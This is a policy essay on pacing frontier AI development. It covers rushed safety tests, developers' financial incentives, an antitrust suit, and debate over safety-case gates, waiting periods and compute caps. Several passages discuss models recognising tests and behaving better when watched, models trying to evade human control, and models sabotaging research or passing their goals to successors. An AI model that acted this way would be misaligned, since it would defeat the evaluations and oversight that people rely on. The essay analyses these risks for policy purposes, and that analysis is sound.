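The best-known reports of shortened tests concern older models. In 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged the launch had been stressful for staff. A year later the Financial Times reported that testers who had six months with GPT-4 were getting only days with newer models. OpenAI attributed the shorter tests partly to automation. Both reports relied mainly on unnamed sources, and neither established that longer tests would have stopped OpenAI from releasing a model.

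OpenAI is also a prominent example of people with a financial stake replacing the decision-makers. In November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Investors pressed for his return, and nearly all the staff, many of whom were about to sell shares, threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. The board had complained about Altman's candour, not about a particular model, so this was not a gate decision. But a board that lost that dispute might hesitate to block a profitable model.

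Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors and affect its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). A delay of six weeks would halve a three-month lead. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay very substantial because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

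*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its cash at $131 billion. The company raised another $81 billion in November in the largest initial share sale on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). It will still need future revenue to pay for most of that computing power, and that revenue depends on new models.

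These commitments probably create pressure to keep training and releasing models. But no public evidence shows that a developer continued a particular dangerous run in 2026 because of them, and some evidence suggests the opposite. OpenAI paused RL while preparing to sell shares, and Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after its shares began trading.

### When other people bear the cost

A developer can make a decision that is right for its own finances and wrong for everyone else. In an illustrative example, finishing a training run costs 60 and brings in 500, with a 3% chance of 20,000 in harm. The expected harm is 600. If the revenue is a fair measure of the run's benefits, society loses 160 on average:

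500 − 60 − 600 = −160

If the developer has to bear only a tenth of the harm, it expects to gain 380:

500 − 60 − 60 = 380

Managers who reasoned perfectly and ignored past spending would finish this run if they considered only the company's finances. They would stop only if the company had to bear more than about 73% of the harm.

Society is better off stopping the run once the chance of disaster exceeds 2.2%, but the developer gains by continuing until it exceeds 22%. The conflict therefore exists at any risk between those figures, not only at 3%. Within that range, better tests would not change a decision based on profit alone.

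However, revenue is only a rough measure of benefit. If customers gained 200 more than they paid, society would gain 40 overall and finishing would be the right choice. If half of the revenue came from customers who would otherwise have bought an equally good model from a rival, society would lose 410.

Rivals also make it harder for a developer to stop alone. If another company is certain to do an equally dangerous run, a developer that halts gives up its 380 and the public still faces the same risk. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support an international system for slowing development. They wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

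These employees know the companies well, so their account is good evidence that people inside feel the pressure. It is weaker evidence that one company would achieve nothing by stopping on its own, because a rival may be months behind or may also stop once it learns about the danger.

### Common rules and the antitrust lawsuit

A drug company doesn't fall behind its rivals by running a Phase III trial, because the FDA requires evidence from them too. A rule that applied to every AI developer would work the same way. If all developers had to stop, none would lose customers to a competitor that carried on.

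Amodei has proposed a law requiring tests by government agencies or organisations they license. Ortutay reports that he also wants to block training or release when models reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. But a national law would not cover developers abroad, and Amodei estimates that Chinese models are usually only six to 12 months behind. Large companies might also shape the rules to suit themselves, for instance by supporting tests that a small competitor couldn't afford.

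Developers could act sooner by agreeing to slow down together, but competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they offer customers. On 18 September 2026, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, seeking to represent subscribers across the United States. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down and that this makes subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

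Most of the alleged coordination took place in public on 12 September. Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, all responded favourably that day. The plaintiffs will have to show that this amounted to an agreement, since companies may express similar opinions or independently decide to be careful. The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

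The companies can't assume that good intentions would protect a real agreement from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that a general claim that competition is dangerous is no defence.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that companies need not wait for an exemption to begin safety work. Each position makes sense for a different kind of activity. A company can publish its own test results or halt its own run without anyone's agreement, but a shared limit on how fast companies train carries much more legal risk. Even if the lawsuit fails, it may discourage companies from discussing such a limit.

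### Liability and pay

If developers had to pay for all the harm they caused, their financial interest would match society's more closely. Vioxx shows why this is difficult in practice. The drug brought Merck about $11 billion in revenue and had reportedly cost it nearly $6 billion in litigation by 2014. These figures don't show whether Merck profited overall, because revenue is not profit. But Merck paid most of the litigation costs years after the key decisions. The lawsuits also revealed the death counts that Psaty and Kronmal used.

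Liability is also limited by what a company can pay. If the developer in the example had assets worth 1,000, it could not pay for 20,000 in harm. Its expected liability would be 30, so it would still expect to gain 410 from finishing the run. Compulsory insurance could help by making the developer pay for the risk before training, but insurers have little experience to base a price on.

*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". No court could collect damages for harm on that scale, so a gate has to prevent it.

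Companies can also tie executives' pay to safety, as OpenAI has begun to do by counting safety in some managers' performance reviews. But an executive with $50 million in shares gains $5 million if an on-time launch raises the share price by 10%, so a $1 million safety bonus would offset only a fifth of that. A bonus for having no incidents could also encourage staff to hide them. It would be safer to reward prompt reporting and hold back part of everyone's bonus for several years, in case a serious problem comes to light.

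### When caution pays

A company can also benefit commercially from a reputation for being careful. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect.

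Amodei concedes that competition also drives a race to the bottom, and that a leading company speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but this is the company's own account. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety non-profit Fathom told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left if the company had not paused in August. Losing its best researchers also loses a company money, so caution can be in its commercial interest.

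Investors don't always punish a delay. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped after it postponed its next training run by six weeks. One rise is weak evidence, because investors may have been reacting to something else or may have thought six weeks too short to matter. Shares in AstraZeneca and Pfizer fell when they halted trials because patients had become ill or died, whereas Anthropic reported no incident. A developer that halts a run because its tests have found a serious danger can't count on its shares rising.

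## Whether evidence-based gates are the right tool for AI training

The gates described so far all depend on judging whether a particular model is safe enough to continue with. Some people who want AI development to slow down think such gates are the wrong way to slow it, because nobody can yet make that judgment reliably.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues in detail against evidence-based gates on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. Westover opposes a rule under which a company must argue convincingly, before deploying a model, that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors are unconvinced, the company must halt development until it has dealt with their concerns. Westover supports assessing risk, but thinks this rule would stop companies too late and would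 probably let dangerous models through.

### Danger before deployment

Westover imagines a magic box that always correctly predicts whether deploying a model would cause direct harm. If a company halted only when the box predicted harm, someone could still steal a nearly finished model, or the algorithms for building one, and use what they stole without the developer's safeguards. Westover links to recent press reports of security researchers getting inside Anthropic, which make such theft plausible.

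The Hugging Face breach also supports the premise. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models responsible were still in internal cybersecurity tests, with safeguards reduced so that testers could see their full abilities.

Leading supporters of gates now want them at earlier stages as well as before release. OpenAI would require safety documents before a frontier RL run continues. Amodei wants companies to assess risks, including security risks, each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally. He also wants the government to be able to block either step.

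American drug regulators also had to move their gates earlier. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative, in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept rejecting the application as incomplete, and the drug never went on sale there. But the company had already handed out about 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for what it called clinical trials, and some of the patients' babies were born with severe limb defects. Since 1963, companies have had to submit their plans to the FDA before they test a new drug in people.

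Westover's first premise is therefore a good objection to gates that come only before deployment, but a much weaker objection to gates that start before training. It still applies to stolen algorithms, because a go or stop decision on one model doesn't protect the rest of a company's research. Protecting that research requires a security standard for the whole company.

### Braking near the edge

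Westover compares the rule to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. The brakes may work more slowly than expected, even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is.

Suppose a developer wants to stay below 100 on an index of dangerous ability. Its models gain two points a week, its tests can be wrong by three points, and it needs three weeks to test a model, make a decision and halt the work. It should start the process at

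100 − 3 − (3 × 2) = 91

If progress speeds up to five points a week, the right starting point drops to 82. A developer that still waited for 91 would reach 106 before it stopped, even if its tests were exactly right.

A stopping criterion based on a projected score can include this margin, so a gate doesn't have to be close to the limit. But the developer has to know roughly where the limit is and how fast its models will improve, and that rate is hardest to predict when AI is speeding up the research. The premise is still a reason to set wide margins.

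Westover argues that stopping early also makes a company more credible, because a promise to stop later is hard to trust, while a company that makes a sacrifice now shows rivals and governments that it is serious. Anthropic's decision to drop its 2023 promise to pause strengthens this argument. However, Westover concedes that slightly more capable models might help companies secure their systems, so poor security today isn't a conclusive reason to stop.

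### Showing that a capable model is safe

Westover's central claim is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe.

Supporters of safety cases concede much of this. OpenAI treats full safety cases as something to work towards. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) describes the science of AI loss of control as being at an early stage, with no settled way to measure whether a model might undermine human control. Cotra sees a valuable role for outside auditors but worries that talk of verifying and auditing implies the science is more advanced than it is.

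Suppose reviewers of a safety case think there is a 10% chance that a model would try to evade control, and they can approve it only if that chance is below 1%. The odds must fall from 1:9 to below 1:99, so the evidence must be more than 11 times as likely to come from a safe model as from a dangerous one. If every safe model passes a test but half of dangerous models also pass, one pass lowers the risk only to about 5%. Passing four such tests would lower it to 0.7% if their errors were independent. If the same dangerous models pass every time because they recognise tests, the risk stays at about 5%.

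Amodei is more optimistic and writes that developers can make the risks very small with the right choices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but objects that Amodei gives no argument for the rest of his claim. The objection is fair because success with current models is limited evidence about much more capable ones.

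Westover's claim therefore still holds, but it isn't enough to show that gates would fail. If nobody can show that a model is safe, an honest reviewer should refuse permission. Kelsey could refuse to approve thalidomide because the company hadn't shown it was safe, even without proof that it was harmful.

### Approval under pressure

The argument against gates depends on reviewers saying yes when they should say no. Westover expects safety cases to be complicated, with no agreed standard for judging them, and expects strong pressure to continue. Auditors would then accept weak arguments, and companies would carry on as before with the auditors' approval. Auditors might also favour some companies for reasons unrelated to safety.

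The history of aducanumab suggests this worry is realistic. The FDA approved the drug although only one of 11 advisers considered its favourable trial strong evidence. The agency had decades of experience and an established legal standard, which a new AI regulator would lack.

Amodei proposes giving outsiders more power through licensed testers, evaluators inside the companies and a government that can block dangerous models. The government would have to follow a defined procedure, meant to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland (2026), who writes for the same group as Westover, supports these measures in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland expects disputed judgements but thinks they would be better than trusting companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

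These measures would weaken the influence of a company's financial interests, but they wouldn't by themselves produce better evidence. A government that feared falling behind China might also approve a weak argument. So this premise also holds, and combined with the lack of reliable methods, it is a strong reason not to rely on gates alone. Nobody has yet run such a system for frontier AI, so we can only guess how often reviewers would give in to pressure.

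A gate can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Westover warns that companies would have less reason to run models on tasks where the models might misbehave, such as cybersecurity tests. A regulator could reduce this effect by making the tests compulsory and treating a missing result as a failure.

Members of the AI Futures Project have disagreed more about the timing of evidence-based gates than about the principle. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (August 2026) wrote that their best guess at the ideal system was a maximum level of risk enforced by independent assessors. They warned that this system would take longer to prepare and might be hard to run competently. One attraction is that companies could go faster with a strong safety case and would benefit from choosing safer algorithms, even if those used more computing power.

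One example of a risk limit is a 1% chance per month of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would run a total risk of about 11%. Assessors also have no reliable way to tell a 1% risk from a 3% risk.

### Where the drug comparison breaks down

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell found that simply copying the agency would suit AI poorly. The product is hard to define, nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms, the harms can spread, and many different parties build, modify and run a model. They thought regulators could overcome some of these problems by improving the tests and learning from other kinds of AI regulation first.

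*Certified Safe* (2024) draws on their work but is more favourable to approval by a regulator. It proposes that the largest AI projects need two approvals, one before training and one before deployment. It also sets out seven steps, three of them urgent, that it considers necessary to make such a system possible.

The main differences between drugs and models don't all weaken the case for gates:

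| | Drug trial | Frontier model | What follows for gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the risk | Mostly volunteers who consented | Outsiders as well | Stricter and earlier gates |
| Comparison group | Patients randomly assigned to a placebo | Possible in small studies, not for a worldwide release | Less certainty about the largest harms |
| Response to being tested | None | The model may behave better | Clean results deserve less weight |
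| After a refusal | The drug stays on the shelf | Someone may steal the weights and run many copies | A refusal needs strong security to be effective |

Drug trials can keep people's expectations from biasing the results by not telling patients and doctors who received the drug. AI testers would have to prevent the model from detecting that it is being tested, which is much harder. This difference weakens the comparison most because it affects the evidence on which every gate depends.

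Defining the product is also a serious problem. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) explains that safety engineers first define a system's boundary and operating conditions, and usually concentrate on its intended use. The FDA can do something similar because it approves a drug for a particular disease at particular doses. A general-purpose model has no such specified use, and may write software, give medical advice and direct other AI agents.

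*Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* suggests narrowing the permitted uses so that developers can test them properly. That could work for release and much internal use. It would help less during RL, when the developer is trying to give the model a wide range of skills.

The same essay points out that drug trials are not designed to test whether someone could use the product to attack others. It estimates the cost of a comparable standard of evidence. Testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 groups with $1 million each could get dangerous help from a model. At $1 million per attempt, that would cost $3 billion, or 100 times the essay's figure for a Phase III trial. Cheaper tests would support a weaker claim.

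### Two tools that need no verdict

Westover would prefer to slow down AI research as a whole, without first deciding which models are dangerous. One way to do this is a *waiting period*, during which a company may not use a new model for AI research. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait for each new frontier model. Amodei proposes an initial legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. Westover suggests six months, and Lifland and colleagues suggested nine.

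The wait gives people time to find a model's faults before it helps build its successor. It also delays the point at which a model could sabotage AI research or shape the next model to share its own goals.

An alternative to evidence-based gates is a cap on the share of computing power that a company may spend on making its models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap of 15%. In its example of a company today, the share is 64%. The company could use the rest to serve customers and do safety research. The company would record every computing job and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them.

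Both tools still require some judgement. Amodei's waiting period covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so somebody has to decide what is significant, and a company might avoid the wait by introducing a large improvement in small steps. If the wait applied only to a developer's own staff, a rival could buy access to the new model and use it for research first. Under a cap, auditors would have to separate research that makes models more capable from research that doesn't, although some safety work also makes them more capable.

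In the longer version of their proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) apply the cap to any work that makes models more capable, even if it also improves safety. They admit that determined cheating could defeat their basic audit, but think extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. A waiting period would need similar audits, as Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, because a company could otherwise use the new model on unmonitored computers. Even so, finding out which model a company used for a job is easier than finding out whether that model is safe.

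In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) consider compute caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately while a waiting period has more lasting benefits.

### How long the delays might be

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much each measure would delay more capable AI. Lifland gives the figures for the pretraining delay and the waiting periods, and Larsen and Dean give the figure for the cap:

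| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI can do all AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90 day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months, respectively |
| 15% cap from January 2027 | About a year until AI research begins to accelerate itself very rapidly |

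The figures for the first three measures are medians from a wide range of simulated outcomes. Larsen and Dean call theirs a rough estimate. In the group's model, an AI system's ability depends on its effective compute, which equals

total training computation × software efficiency

Software efficiency rises with research effort, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. Research effort comes from people, AI systems and experiments that use computing power. These experiments matter most during the period of rapid progress, and the group estimated their current importance by polling AI researchers.

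These assumptions explain why Anthropic's six-week delay has so little effect in the model. Research continues during the delay, so the postponed run starts with better methods. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. One likely reason is that the model applies each new algorithm to all past training without using any more computing power, while a real company has to use computing power on training to benefit from it. The estimate measures only how long capabilities are delayed. If Anthropic starts its run with much better security, the six weeks could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive at almost the same time.

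A waiting period matters more over time because AI does more of the research. At first, a model from 75 days ago may be nearly as useful as the newest one, but using it becomes a bigger handicap once progress is much faster. Lifland assumed that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement, and calls this assumption generous.

A simpler formula gives a rough check on the estimate for the cap. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

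labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

If a company cuts the share of its computing used for research from 64% to 15% and the amount of labour stays the same, progress slows to (15/64)^0.45, or about 52% of its former rate. At that pace, work that would have taken one year takes almost two, so a delay of about a year is plausible. But because the cap limits only the share of computing used for research, progress would return to about 85% of the original rate if the company then tripled its total computing power.

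Tadepalli also uses this kind of model to reinterpret METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. After allowing for growth in research computing, he puts AI's share below half. If he is right, that favours a cap over a waiting period, which restricts only AI labour.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models progress as dependent on how fast computing power grows, so halving that growth also halves growth in the length of the tasks that AI can complete. On this view, a one-time cut in computing power delays a company by roughly the time it needs to regrow what it lost. If computing power tripled every year, recovering from a cut from 64% to 15% would take about 16 months. The different approaches give similar answers, which is mildly reassuring, but they all rely on trends that might not continue.

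A delay also has to be used well. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a developer that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and making its models more capable. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed was 75%, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cut it to 51%. That was within one percentage point of the result under the best rule Gan tested that also slowed capability research.

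This result suggests that safety research may matter more than the delay. In Larsen and Dean's illustration of a slowdown, customers' share rises from 19% to 51%, while research that doesn't make models more capable gets only 11%. However, Gan's figures depend on how much the danger falls with extra safety research, which nobody has measured well.

### Stopping too much

Any of these measures could also do harm by stopping too much or by giving the lead to a more reckless developer. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to halt AI and then resume from a worse position. Leicht prefers adjusting the speed of development as risks change, but complains that nobody has defined how that would work.

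*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI takes over more of the research, that advantage would let the United States run more AI researchers and more experiments. Parrack acknowledges that China might pool its computing power when American companies can't. If five American companies split the US total equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much as all of China. Export controls could also fail. The argument therefore supports a limited slowdown more strongly than a long halt by one country.

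A strict standard could require a very long halt. *We're Not Ready*, an earlier essay on pauses and AI safety policies, warns that even decades might not be enough to develop adequate protection. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, replies that stopping too much would do far less harm than failing to stop a dangerous system. Grace also thinks people are unlikely to forget forever about a technology they find so valuable. This responds well to the fear that development would never restart, but less well to the fear that rivals would continue during the halt.

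In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, takes both sides of the argument seriously. The case for restraint is that safety work takes time, and having too little time before the next stage of AI development could lead to human extinction. He argues that anyone who accepts that time could run short but opposes any serious slowdown has no plan for surviving that situation. He therefore makes a strong case for starting now to build the means to slow down, in case later evidence shows that a slowdown is necessary.

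Carlsmith also describes several ways that restraint could backfire. It could concentrate power in a few governments or projects, or give authoritarian states an advantage. A badly run slowdown could provoke a political backlash without making anyone safer. Restraint could also build up an *overhang*, a stock of unused progress that arrives suddenly when the restraint ends. Governments can track large numbers of chips more easily than new algorithms, and better algorithms make any chips outside their control more powerful. An international halt might therefore hold only for a limited time. Carlsmith still thinks restraint is worth a serious effort.

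He distinguishes *red-lighting* (halting further progress) from *green-lighting* (approving the next step once it is safe enough). Green-lighting would be especially hard between countries, because a joint body might need to see each country's secret algorithms to judge their safety. Waiting periods and caps can give researchers time to develop better tests, but when a government considers lifting these limits, someone will still have to judge whether the next model is safe enough.
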